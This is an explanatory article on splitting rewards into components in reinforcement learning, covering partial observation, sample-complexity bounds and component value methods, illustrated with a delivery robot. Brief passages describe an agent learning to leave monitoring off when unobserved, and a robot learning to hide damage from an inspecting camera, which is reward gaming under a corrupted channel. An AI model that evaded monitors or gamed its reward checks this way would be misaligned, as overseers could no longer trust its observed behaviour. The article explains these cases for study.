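# Splitting a reward into components in reinforcement learning, and learning when only some components are observed

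## What it means to split a reward, and what it means to see only part of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total reward in the long run. Designers use the reward to convey what they want, and they usually want more than one thing. They commonly score each thing separately, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Most algorithms then learn from the sum alone.

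Reward decomposition means passing each score to the learner separately. Each score is a component reward, and the weighted sum of all the components is the total reward. The total includes every component that matters to the designers, even if nobody measures it.

A delivery robot earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers, loses 2 for each unit of battery charge it uses, and loses 30 for each item it breaks. On Monday it delivers four parcels, uses five units of charge and breaks a vase, for a total reward of 40 − 10 − 30 = 0. On Tuesday it delivers one parcel, uses five units and breaks nothing, for a total of 10 − 10 = 0. The total is the same on both days, even though the robot's behavior needs quite different corrections.

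### Policies, returns and values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out its vocabulary. A state $s_t$ describes the situation at time $t$ fully enough that the next state depends only on it and on the action taken, so $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. For the robot, the state might be its position, charge and load. An action $a_t \in \mathcal{A}$ is a move available to the agent, such as turning left or putting a parcel down. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent learns by changing $\pi$.

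The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, which adds up rewards over time and counts later ones for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a parcel the robot delivers ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as one it delivers immediately.

Since the future is uncertain, algorithms work with expected returns. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

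$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\, a_0=a\right]$$

Averaging $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that the policy might choose gives the value of the state, $V^\pi(s)$. The advantage compares one action with that average:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the robot reaches a fork between a short cobbled street and a long smooth road. The Q-value is 7 for the cobbled street and 13 for the smooth road. If the current policy picks each half the time, the state's value is 10, so the advantage is −3 for the cobbled street and +3 for the smooth road. Many algorithms scale their updates by the advantage, so an update here would make the policy more likely to choose the smooth road.

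All of this depends on working out which action, step or agent caused a reward, a problem called credit assignment. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, pointing to the vast number of internal decisions behind any final success. Suppose the robot loads a vase under a heavy crate at nine o'clock, and the vase breaks on a kerb forty minutes later. The robot is penalised at the kerb for a mistake it made in the depot. Pignatelli and colleagues define the problem as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from experience, and they distinguish this from finding good actions. If the first turn out of the depot settled the whole day's result, every later action would be optimal, because no alternative would be better, but none would deserve any credit.

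Splitting the reward helps with part of this. If the learner knows that it lost the 30 points because of a breakage, it can ignore choices that affect only the battery. It still has to trace the breakage from the kerb back to the crate.

### The value of a sum is the sum of the values

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the total reward as a weighted sum of $m$ components:

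$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

The robot has three: parcels delivered ($w_1 = 10$), charge used ($w_2 = -2$) and items broken ($w_3 = -30$). Each has its own component value function $Q_i^\pi$, the expected discounted sum of that component alone under the policy $\pi$. Write $G_i$ for the discounted return from component $i$ alone, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\cdot \mid s,a]$ for an expected value when the agent starts in state $s$ with action $a$. The total value then follows in two lines:

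$$
\begin{aligned}
G &= \sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{i} w_i R_i(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{i} w_i G_i \\
Q^\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s,a] = \sum_{i} w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_i \mid s,a] = \sum_{i} w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line replaces $R$ with the weighted sum and swaps the order of summation. The second uses the linearity of expectation, the rule that the expected value of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected values. The rule holds even for quantities that rise and fall together, as when rough roads both drain the battery and break the goods. Each component can also be a complicated function of the state, such as a damage score that climbs steeply with the force of an impact, because only the final sum has to be linear.

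The derivation needs a fixed policy because every expectation in it averages over the same future behaviour. The identity fails if each component's value is instead computed under the policy that is best for that component.

Here is the fork again, with the component values filled in.

| Route | Parcels | Charge | Items broken | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbled street | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 30 − 8 − 15 = 7 |
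| Smooth road | 3 | 7 | 0.1 | 30 − 14 − 3 = 13 |

Because the weights are not part of the component values, a designer can change the weights without estimating the values again. Cutting the breakage penalty from 30 to 10 gives 17 for the cobbles and 15 for the smooth road, which reverses the ranking. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that the component values describe the current policy, and that a robot retrained under the new weights would behave differently, which would change its component values.

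### A sum with weights and a vector without them

Without weights, we can't tell from the table which route is better, because the cobbles use less charge but the smooth road breaks fewer goods. With the other two weights as they are, the routes tie at a breakage penalty of 15, so someone has to decide whether the penalty for a broken item should be more or less than that.

This is the starting point of multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the reward is a vector with one entry per objective. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains that vector values only partially order policies, because one policy can beat another on the first objective and lose on the second. Ranking all policies requires a scalarization function, which turns each vector into a single number. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes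 that if this function is a weighted sum with known weights, the problem becomes an ordinary single-objective one.

Researchers dispute whether that conversion is always possible. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one received number. Roijers and colleagues reply with cases where the conversion is impossible or unwise. The weights may not exist yet when learning has to happen, as when a transport system's pollution costs depend on a credit price that changes daily. People may also disagree about the weights or be unable to state them, for example when asked how many minutes of commuting a beautiful view is worth. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also object that an engineer who picks the weights is guessing at somebody else's preferences, such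 as those of a government that runs a reservoir.

Another difficulty arises when everyone agrees on the goal but it isn't a weighted sum of the components. Suppose the delivery company scores each day by the number of parcels delivered to whichever half of town gets fewer. Ten deliveries north and ten south score 10, while twenty north and none south score 0. Scoring each delivery separately would always give 0, because each one serves only one half of town. The rule therefore has to be applied to the day's totals, but methods that build up values one step at a time rely on rewards that add.

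These problems don't arise for a reward decomposed as in the identity above, because we assume that the weights exist, that the total ranks any two policies, and that the components are extra information about a single goal. That assumption is substantial, and it can hold even when the learner doesn't know every weight.

### Splitting by aspect, by agent and by time step

The robot's reward splits by aspect, so each component scores a different quality of the same behaviour. The reward for MacGlashan and colleagues' simulated spacecraft splits the same way, into a reward for landing and penalties for crashing and for running the engines. Rubrics, which are weighted lists of written criteria for a language model's response, also split a reward by aspect. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $\sum_k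 w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $c_k$ and $s$ is the score on that criterion.

A company with twenty robots can also split its reward by agent. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) describes a city where each traffic signal decides independently when to change colour, and performance depends on the throughput at all the stops. Each agent has a local reward that depends on its own state and action. The global reward is the average of the local ones, so in the notation above every weight is $1/n$ for $n$ agents. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) uses a plain sum, and points out that adding the rewards discards information about which agent contributed what. One risk of local rewards is that a robot that learns only from its own deliveries gets no reward for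 leaving the last charging point free for another robot.

The remaining way to split a reward is by time. In a sense the return is already split this way, since it is a sum of step rewards weighted by powers of $\gamma$, but problems differ in how finely the split is reported. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments, with one report at the end of each. Setting $m = H$ gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and $m = 1$ gives one score for the whole episode. Some episode scores can't be written as a sum of step rewards. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) calls those that can "sum-decomposable". A bonus for visiting both halves of town would not be sum-decomposable unless the state kept a record of the first visit.

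These splits can be used in any combination. For example, twenty robots, each rewarded on three aspects at each of a hundred steps, produce 6,000 component rewards. An operator could report all of them or combine them into a single number.

### Four kinds of partial observation

Monday's trip, with its four parcels, five units of charge and one broken vase, could reach the learner in any of these forms.

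| What happens to the breakage component | What the learner receives |
|---|---|
| Only the total is reported | 0 |
| It is reported sometimes | 4 parcels, 5 units, and either "1 broken" or "no report" |
| It is never reported | 4 parcels, 5 units |
| A judge who errs reports it | 4 parcels, 5 units, and either "1 broken" or "0 broken" |

In every row, the robot may know exactly where it is and what it is carrying. These cases differ from the better-known partially observable Markov decision process, where the missing information concerns the state of the environment, as *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains.

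A learner that receives only the total reward has one equation with several unknowns. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine scores by shooting sharks and by rescuing divers, but the learner receives a single score. Rewards can also be summed over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a learner that knows every state it visited and every action it took, but receives only the sum of the rewards at the end. One such sum generally doesn't determine the individual rewards. A rater's thumbs up or down provides even less information. Du and colleagues model this rating as random, with a thumbs up more likely when the hidden sum is higher.

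A reward may also be visible only some of the time, as when an inspector opens the parcels at the depot only on weekdays. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes such situations with a second process, the monitor, which either shows the environment's reward or hides it. For example, when a human supervisor leaves the room, the task and the rewards the supervisor would have given stay the same, but the agent no longer sees those rewards. The monitor can also impose a penalty for its use, which the agent always sees. The agent's objective is therefore the sum of two components, one always visible and one visible only at times.

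The agent must treat a missing report differently from a report of zero. If the robot recorded "0 broken" every weekend, it would learn that weekend breakages carry no penalty. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) therefore marks unobservable rewards with a separate symbol, ⊥, and distinguishes this setting from sparse rewards, which are mostly zero but always visible. The agent's actions can also determine which rewards it observes. In one example, the agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. The best policy is to leave monitoring off and go straight to a reward that the agent receives without observing. However, the agent has to press the button and take the penalty first to learn that this policy is best. The delivery robot would face the same choice if it could use battery charge on a detour past the inspector.

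If nobody ever opens the parcels, breakage becomes a hidden component, which counts toward the total reward but is never observed by the learner. The proxy reward is the sum of the visible components. At the fork, it is 30 − 8 = 22 for the cobbles and 30 − 14 = 16 for the smooth road, so the cobbles rank higher under the proxy but lower under the total reward. More experience doesn't correct this, because the robot would receive the same data whether or not the company minded breakages. The breakage penalty is therefore not identifiable, meaning that no data the learner could collect would determine it. Kazemipour and colleagues express the same idea as a set of decision processes that have the same dynamics and monitor but different rewards, and that the agent cannot tell apart.

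Monitored decision processes assume a truthful monitor, which may hide a reward but never alters it. Without that assumption, the judge supplying the reward can make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) distinguishes the true reward $\dot r$ from the observed reward $\hat r = C_s(\dot r)$, where the corruption function $C_s$ depends on the state. For judges that answer yes or no, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines a false-positive rate $\rho^+$, at which the judge rewards something wrong, and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$, at which it rejects something right.

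Suppose a camera checks each parcel for broken contents, missing 20% of the broken ones ($\rho^+ = 0.2$) and wrongly flagging 5% of the sound ones ($\rho^- = 0.05$). If 20 out of 100 parcels contain something broken, the camera on average flags 16 of them, misses 4, and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 sound parcels. The average total is 20 reported breakages, which is correct, even though eight parcels are misclassified. The learner can tell when a report is missing, but not when it is wrong. Because the corruption depends on the state, the robot's behaviour can also change how often errors occur, for instance if it learns to set each parcel down with the dented side away from the camera.

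## Why separate reward signals need less experience

Suppose a delivery company has 400 robots, and every morning each robot chooses between two routes. The right route for that robot earns 1, and the other earns 0. If each robot receives its own reward, the fleet needs only one morning to learn the right routes, because any robot that earned 0 switches to the other route. If the company announces only the share of robots that chose correctly, the fleet may need more than 21 mornings to come close to a perfect score, whatever algorithm it uses.

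Bagnell and Ng built this deliberately easy problem to show how much a learner can lose by seeing only a total. There are $n$ agents with two actions each, a single state and a single step, so there is nothing to plan. Their theorem covers every algorithm that learns from the average reward alone. For any such algorithm, some assignment of right actions forces it to use at least

$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}$$

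trials before its expected score comes within 0.05 of the best possible average. The logarithms are natural.

### Counting the answers an algorithm can give

The average of $n$ rewards that are each 0 or 1 has only $n+1$ possible values, so $m$ trials that each report this average can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different sequences of reports. A deterministic algorithm always returns the same final policy for the same sequence, so it can output at most $(n+1)^m$ policies, even if it uses earlier reports to choose each trial's actions.

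Now let a coin flip decide which action is right for each agent. A policy fixed in advance will be right for about half of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, puts the probability of its being right for 90% or more at no higher than $e^{-0.32n}$. The probability that at least one of the algorithm's possible outputs is that good is then at most

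$$(n+1)^m\, e^{-0.32n}.$$

Setting this equal to 1/4 and solving for $m$ gives the formula. With fewer trials, the algorithm ends up below 90% at least three times in four, so its expected score is below $\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times 0.9 = 0.925$. This is an average over all the coin flips, so the expected score must be below 0.925 for at least one assignment. Random choices inside the algorithm don't help, since a randomised algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones and the same bound on the average applies to each.

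For 400 agents the formula gives about 21 trials, and for 100,000 agents about 2,800. Bagnell and Ng give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, and write that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days, or 274 years. Their estimate leaves out the formula's constant and logarithm. With both included, the formula gives less than eight years, but this is a lower bound, so learning could take longer.

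### Weighing coins

Mathematicians solved a version of this problem in the 1960s, as a puzzle about coins. Some of $n$ coins are counterfeit, and the counterfeits differ from the genuine coins by a known weight. Weighing a group of coins on a scale therefore reveals how many of them are counterfeit. The goal is to find the smallest number of weighings, all planned in advance, that is guaranteed to identify every counterfeit.

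To turn the robots into coins, call a robot "counterfeit" if the first route is the right one for it. On the first morning every robot takes the first route, and the report gives the number of counterfeits, $k$. On each later morning a chosen group $S$ takes the first route and everyone else takes the second. If $S$ contains $c$ counterfeits, the number of correct robots is

$$c + (n - |S|) - (k - c).$$

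Only $c$ is unknown here, so the report is equivalent to weighing $S$. *The Exact Asymptotic Constant in the Metric Dimension of Jaccard Space* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) uses the same method, one extra measurement that reveals the count, to solve a problem about distances between sets.

The puzzle takes about $2n/\log_2 n$ weighings, and the approximation becomes exact as $n$ grows. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) credits the lower bound to Erdős and Rényi and, independently, to Moser. Lindström found designs that match it, as did Cantor and Mills. Lindström's design handles 400 coins in 119 weighings, while the formula gives 93.

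| Agents | Bagnell and Ng's minimum, total only | Lindström's design plus one trial, total only | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 21 | 120 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 2,800 | 14,700 | 1 |

The first two columns of trials differ partly because solving the coin puzzle requires getting every answer right, while Bagnell and Ng require only a nearly perfect policy. Their proof also counts each report as carrying more information than it usually does. A number with $n+1$ possible values can carry up to $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, but here the values are far from equally likely. When 400 robots guess at random, the number of correct robots averages 200 with a standard deviation of 10, so almost every report lies between 170 and 230. Kjos-Hanssen shows that this clustering leaves only about $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits per report, plus a constant, which explains the 2 in $2n/\log_2 n$.

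### Noise makes the gap wider

Real rewards are noisy, so one morning is rarely enough even with separate reports. Bagnell and Ng therefore prove a second, more general result for agents that have several states and act over $T$ steps, where each agent directly influences at most $B$ neighbours. The learner first explores, then uses data about each agent's neighbourhood to estimate how that agent's state changes and what reward it receives, and finally computes the best policy for the estimated model. The number of trials it needs grows only as $O(\log n)$.

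The logarithm comes from having to get many estimates right at once. In the two-route problem with noisy rewards, the learner estimates one route's average reward for one robot by averaging $c$ observations. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is off by more than 0.1 with probability at most $2e^{-0.02c}$. There are $2n$ such averages for $n$ robots. For all of them to be accurate with 95% probability, it is enough that $c \ge 50\log(80n)$, which is about 520 observations of each route for 400 robots and about 800 for 100,000. A fleet 250 times larger therefore needs only about 50% more observations per robot.

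Small errors in the $n$ separate estimates don't add up to a large one, because a change in one agent's state can affect only a limited number of other agents within $T$ steps, and each agent contributes only $1/n$ of the average reward.

The result depends on two demanding assumptions, that the learner knows which agents are neighbours and that its exploration visits every local situation often enough. The bound also grows steeply with $B$, so it is of little use when every agent affects many others. Computing the best policy for the estimated model may take a lot of computation, which Bagnell and Ng accept because computation is usually easier to get than years of traffic data.

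One experiment used a noisy problem with 400 agents, in which the right action earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. One learner saw each agent's reward, and the other used least squares to estimate these rewards from their total. The first learner needed far fewer trials, and its advantage increased with the number of agents.

Switching to the right action raises an agent's expected reward by 0.6. The agent's own reward has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the change is easy to detect. The sum of 400 such rewards has a standard deviation of 8, even when the learner accounts perfectly for every agent's action. Averaging away the extra noise takes 400 times as many observations, a factor equal to the number of agents.

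A second test used a ring of computers that fail at random and are more likely to fail when a neighbour does. The agents choose which machines to reboot. When a standard policy-learning algorithm used the total reward, the number of samples it needed grew roughly linearly with the size of the network. With neighbourhood rewards, it needed about the same number at every size, up to more than 100 machines. However, this version was not guaranteed to reach the best cooperative policy, because each machine learned only from nearby rewards.

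Bandit theory gives a similar comparison for a single learner. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, and its regret is how far its total reward falls short of what the best fixed choice would have earned. *Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback* (Wen, 2025) summarises results for a learner that picks $S$ of $K$ options in each of $T$ rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable regret is $\sqrt{KST}$ if the learner sees the reward of each chosen option, and $\sqrt{KS^3T}$ if it sees only their sum. The second is $S$ times as large, which Wen relates to the learner getting one observation per round instead of $S$. Since regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a learner that sees only the sum needs $S^2$ times as many rounds to reach the same average regret per round, or a hundred times as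 many visitors for a website that shows each visitor ten items.

### Components that depend on few variables

Separate rewards can also make values easier to learn. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues argue in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a component reward often depends on only a few features of the state, so its value function can be much simpler than the total reward's.

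The first test was a ten-by-ten grid with five fruits placed among ten possible locations. A single value function has to cover every combination of the agent's position and the remaining fruits, about 64,000 in all. A component value function for one location needs only the agent's position and whether a fruit is there, which makes 200 combinations, so all ten components together need 2,000.

This saving requires that each fruit's value not depend on where the other fruits are. If the agent plans a route through all the fruits, the value of the one in the corner does depend on the others, because their positions affect when the agent reaches it. The Hybrid Reward Architecture calculates each component's value for future behaviour that ignores the other components. This keeps the values simple, but they don't describe what the agent will actually do.

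van Seijen and colleagues gave the same neural network to their method and to DQN, a standard algorithm that learns from the total. The network had ten groups of outputs, one for each fruit location, and added them up at the end. DQN corrected the sum, while the new method corrected each group separately and learned clearly better. The researchers then restricted each group's input to the agent's position and its own fruit. That improved the new method further and made DQN worse.

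The method became known for its result on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The system scored 25,304 points from the game's fixed start and 23,770 from random starting points. Human players scored 15,693 and 15,375, and the best earlier programs scored 6,673 and 2,251.

The designers built much of that system by hand. They extracted the positions of objects from the screen and had the system learn a separate value for reaching each of close to 1,800 locations in the maze. They multiplied each value by a number for the object at that location, such as 10 for a pellet. They also added a penalty for touching a ghost, which the game's score does not include, and two components that encouraged exploration.

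The experiments only partly separate these contributions. A3C, another standard algorithm, scored 2,423 from the fixed start when given the object positions and 2,168 when it learned from pixels, so the positions alone explain little of the new system's score. But A3C had no location values, ghost penalty or exploration components. The new system performed very poorly without any exploration component, while every version with at least one passed 10,000 points in training. The 25,304 points are therefore evidence for the whole design, and the split reward was one necessary part of it.

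The same work also reports reaching the game's maximum score of 999,990, but splitting the reward had little to do with that result. For that run, the designers added a component that memorised any sequence of moves that had cleared a level without losing a life, then replayed it. This worked because the emulated game unfolds the same way every time.

### Following each component through time

Splitting the reward can also help when there is a long delay between an action and its reward. A learner can wait for the end of the episode and use the actual return, but every random event along the way adds noise. It can instead update each state's value from its current estimate of the next state's value. This is less noisy, but a reward then takes many episodes to affect the values of much earlier states. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two methods, with 1 meaning the full return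 and 0 meaning the next state's estimate.

*Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024) introduces Chunked-TD, which sets $\lambda$ at each step from the probability that a learned model assigned to what happened next. Credit passes quickly through predictable stretches, and the learner relies on its value estimates where something surprising occurs.

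But irrelevant randomness is surprising too. In one test, the agent must pick up a key on its first move and use it 100 steps later to reach a treasure that gives a reward of 0.01. Four switches also flip at random on every step, and each gives a reward of 0.0025 when on. The switches' total reward over an episode has a standard deviation of about 0.025, two and a half times the treasure's reward. The four switches have 16 possible settings, so even a perfect model gives the next state a probability of about 1/16. With $\lambda$ that low at every step, almost no credit gets from the treasure back to the key.

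The remedy is to give each component its own $\lambda$, based on how predictable that component is. Whether the agent has the key is perfectly predictable from one step to the next, so credit for the treasure goes directly back to the first move, whatever the switches do.

All the learners in the test received the rewards separately and kept a separate value function for each component. Those with one fixed $\lambda$ for all components missed the treasure in an average of 1,881 to 2,688 of 5,000 episodes, depending on $\lambda$. Chunked-TD missed it in 2,285 episodes with a shared $\lambda$ and in 669 with a separate $\lambda$ for each component.

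That is about as good as possible, because the agent had to take some random actions throughout training. If the rate of random actions fell linearly over the first 500 episodes, an agent that knew the right moves from the start would still have missed about 670.

### When splitting changes nothing

The learners with a shared $\lambda$ had separate rewards and gained little from them. A short calculation shows how a split can make no difference at all. In Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of values, suppose each component has its own table and updates it by

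$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^*) - Q_i(s,a)\right].$$

Here $r_i$ is the component's reward, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest total value in the next state $s'$. Multiplying each update by its weight $w_i$ and adding them up gives

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

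which is ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, derive this as a special case of a wider family of algorithms. Given the same experience and the same starting totals, the two learners have identical total values after every step and rank every action identically. The components may be useful to someone who wants to inspect the agent, but they don't make it learn faster.

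So a split speeds up learning only if the learner treats the components differently. It could give each component its own inputs, as in the fruit task, or its own $\lambda$, as with the key. Fatemi and Tavakoli store values on different scales, for instance using a logarithm so that small rewards are still noticeable beside large ones.

Similarly, a table with an entry for every combination of the 400 robots' routes would have $2^{400}$ entries, even if the learner received a separate reward for each robot. The separate rewards save so much experience only because the learner also knows that each robot's reward depends on its own route alone.

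### Tests with neural critics

Modern systems usually store values in neural networks, where improving one estimate can disturb another, so the exact equivalence no longer holds. Many use an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy (the actor) with the help of a value estimator (the critic). Several groups have tested critics that estimate the components separately, with mixed results.

MacGlashan and colleagues split the critic of soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, by reward component and compared this version with the original on eight simulated tasks. Their first attempt did clearly worse than the original. One reason was that soft actor-critic uses two networks to estimate each value and takes the lower estimate to avoid overestimation. Suppose the first network estimates the values of two components as 10 and 4, and the second estimates them as 7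 and 8. The totals are 14 and 15, so the original algorithm would use 14. Taking the lower estimate for each component gives 7 + 4 = 11, which is far too low.

MacGlashan and colleagues fixed this by choosing the network with the lower total and using all of its component estimates. They also added a method to handle conflicts between the components' updates. The corrected version roughly matched the original overall and was clearly better on one task, a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. They do not strongly claim that splitting speeds up learning.

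A study of a robot that walks and uses an arm gave more favourable but less direct evidence. In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with separate critics for walking, arm movement and the timing of its steps. In simulation, the end of the arm was off target by an average of 3.6 centimetres while the robot walked, against 4.4 to 41.8 centimetres when the researchers combined their arm control with three earlier walking controllers. Those controllers differed in more than the number of critics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the reward. The method also rescales the advantages from each critic to a common size before adding them. If the arm's advantages were ten times larger than those for walking, a single critic would mostly reflect the arm, while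 rescaling would give walking equal weight. Even a gain over a single critic could therefore come partly from the changed balance between rewards.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a smaller-scale comparison, in which an image-generating model learned from three rewards at once. The model did better on all three when the critic had a separate output for each reward than when it had a single output for all of them.

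*Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) shows how easily such comparisons mislead. It compares training with one critic and with two on a simulated humanoid robot. While standing, the robot trained with two critics reached its targets in 6.5 time steps on average, 3.5 times faster than the robot trained with one, which took 22.6. But the evaluation held the robot's fingers open, and the single-critic policy had spent most of its training moving them. When Yardımcı let that policy control the fingers again, its time fell to 8.3 steps, and the two-critic policy was only 1.3 times faster.

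Even that remainder may not be due to the critics. The comparison used only one training run of each kind, and the two runs also differed in their training tasks, reward weights and update rules. Yardımcı considers these training differences at least as plausible an explanation, and proposes changing only the critic and repeating each run with at least three random seeds.

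## Which policy each component's value should assume

Component values add up to the value of the total only if they all assume the same future behaviour. A learner that estimates the components separately must therefore settle which later actions each estimate assumes. An estimate could assume the actions best for that component alone, random actions, or the actions the agent will actually take. With a poor choice, the agent can end up standing still next to a reward no matter how long it trains.

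### Adding up values instead of recommendations

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of several subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. At every step, each subagent reports a Q-value for every possible action. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

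Values are more useful to the arbitrator than recommendations because they allow compromise. Suppose one subagent values three actions at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. The sums are 10, 18 and 10, so the arbitrator picks the second action, which neither subagent would have recommended.

Adding values makes sense only if they share a scale. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated rabbit with one subagent for finding food and one for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf subagent's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written them, the rabbit's score settled at a lower level. Rescaling did no harm when they instead gave the arbitrator its own reward and had it learn which subagent to follow in each situation. But someone has to write the extra reward, and an arbitrator that follows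 one subagent at a time can't choose the compromise worth 18.

### Sarsa and local Q-learning

Russell and Zimdars compare two ways for subagents to learn. Both move $Q_i(s,a)$ towards $r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a')$, like the update in the previous section, and differ only in the next action $a'$. Sarsa (state, action, reward, state, action) uses the action the agent actually takes in $s'$. Local Q-learning uses the action with the highest value for component $i$, so two subagents may assume different next actions after the same step.

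With Sarsa, the agent learns the best policy for the total reward if it keeps trying every action while its random exploration gradually fades. This is because all the subagents use the same $a'$, so the weighted sum of their updates is an ordinary Sarsa update on the total reward. Local Q-learning has no such guarantee and can fail even on a small example.

A delivery robot carries one parcel for each of two customers. Each customer's reward is a component with weight 1, and there is no discounting. Action A takes the robot to a fork, where one exit leads to the first customer and the other to the second. The robot has enough battery for only one of these trips. Delivering a parcel earns a reward of 1 for that customer. Action B leaves both parcels at a collection point, which earns 0.6 for each customer.

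Local Q-learning values A at 1 for each customer, because the robot could turn towards either one at the fork. The sum is 2, against 1.2 for B, so the robot chooses A, makes one delivery and earns 1. If the values describe the policy that the robot follows, and it always turns towards the first customer, A is worth 1 + 0 = 1 and the robot chooses B.

The error always goes in the same direction. If penalties count as negative rewards, so that no weight is negative, then

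$$\sum_i w_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s',a').$$

The two sides are equal only when a single action is best for every component with a positive weight. Otherwise, local Q-learning overestimates the next state's value, and more data won't correct the error, because each component's value is accurate for a policy that the agent doesn't follow. The loss can also be arbitrarily large. With ten customers behind ten exits, local Q-learning would value A at 10 and reject an alternative worth 9, although A would still earn only 1.

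### Assuming random later actions

The Hybrid Reward Architecture, the method behind the *Ms. Pac-Man* result, has one version that uses local Q-learning and another that replaces the maximum with an average over all $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions:

$$r_i + \gamma\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} Q_i(s',a').$$

If each component's value assumes that the agent will act at random after its next move, the values add up to the total value of behaving randomly, because every component assumes the same policy. However, the agent actually picks the action with the highest sum at each step.

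The averaging rule leads to the right choice at the robot's fork. Each customer has a half chance of a delivery, so A is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the robot chooses B. Now suppose both customers live in the same building. One exit leads there and earns 1 for each customer, while the other is a dead end that earns nothing. A is now worth 2, since the robot can take the exit that leads to the building. The averaging rule still gives A a value of 1, so the robot chooses B and earns 0.8 less than it could.

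| What each component's value assumes | Value of A, separate customers | Value of A, same building |
|---|---|---|
| The exit best for that component | 2 | 2 |
| A random exit | 1 | 1 |
| The exit best for the total | 1 | 2 |

Local Q-learning and the averaging rule each give both forks the same value. For any one customer the forks are identical, with one exit that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives nothing. The correct value depends on whether the customers' good exits coincide, which can't be determined from one component at a time. With B at 1.2, any rule that evaluates each component separately gets one of the two forks wrong.

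van Seijen and colleagues accept this loss. They describe the averaged values as "semi-consistent", meaning that an agent acting on them does well but not optimally, and they found this to be true of many navigation problems. In their fruit-collecting task, the split learner did better with averaging than with local Q-learning, while DQN, which learned from the total, did better with the usual maximum.

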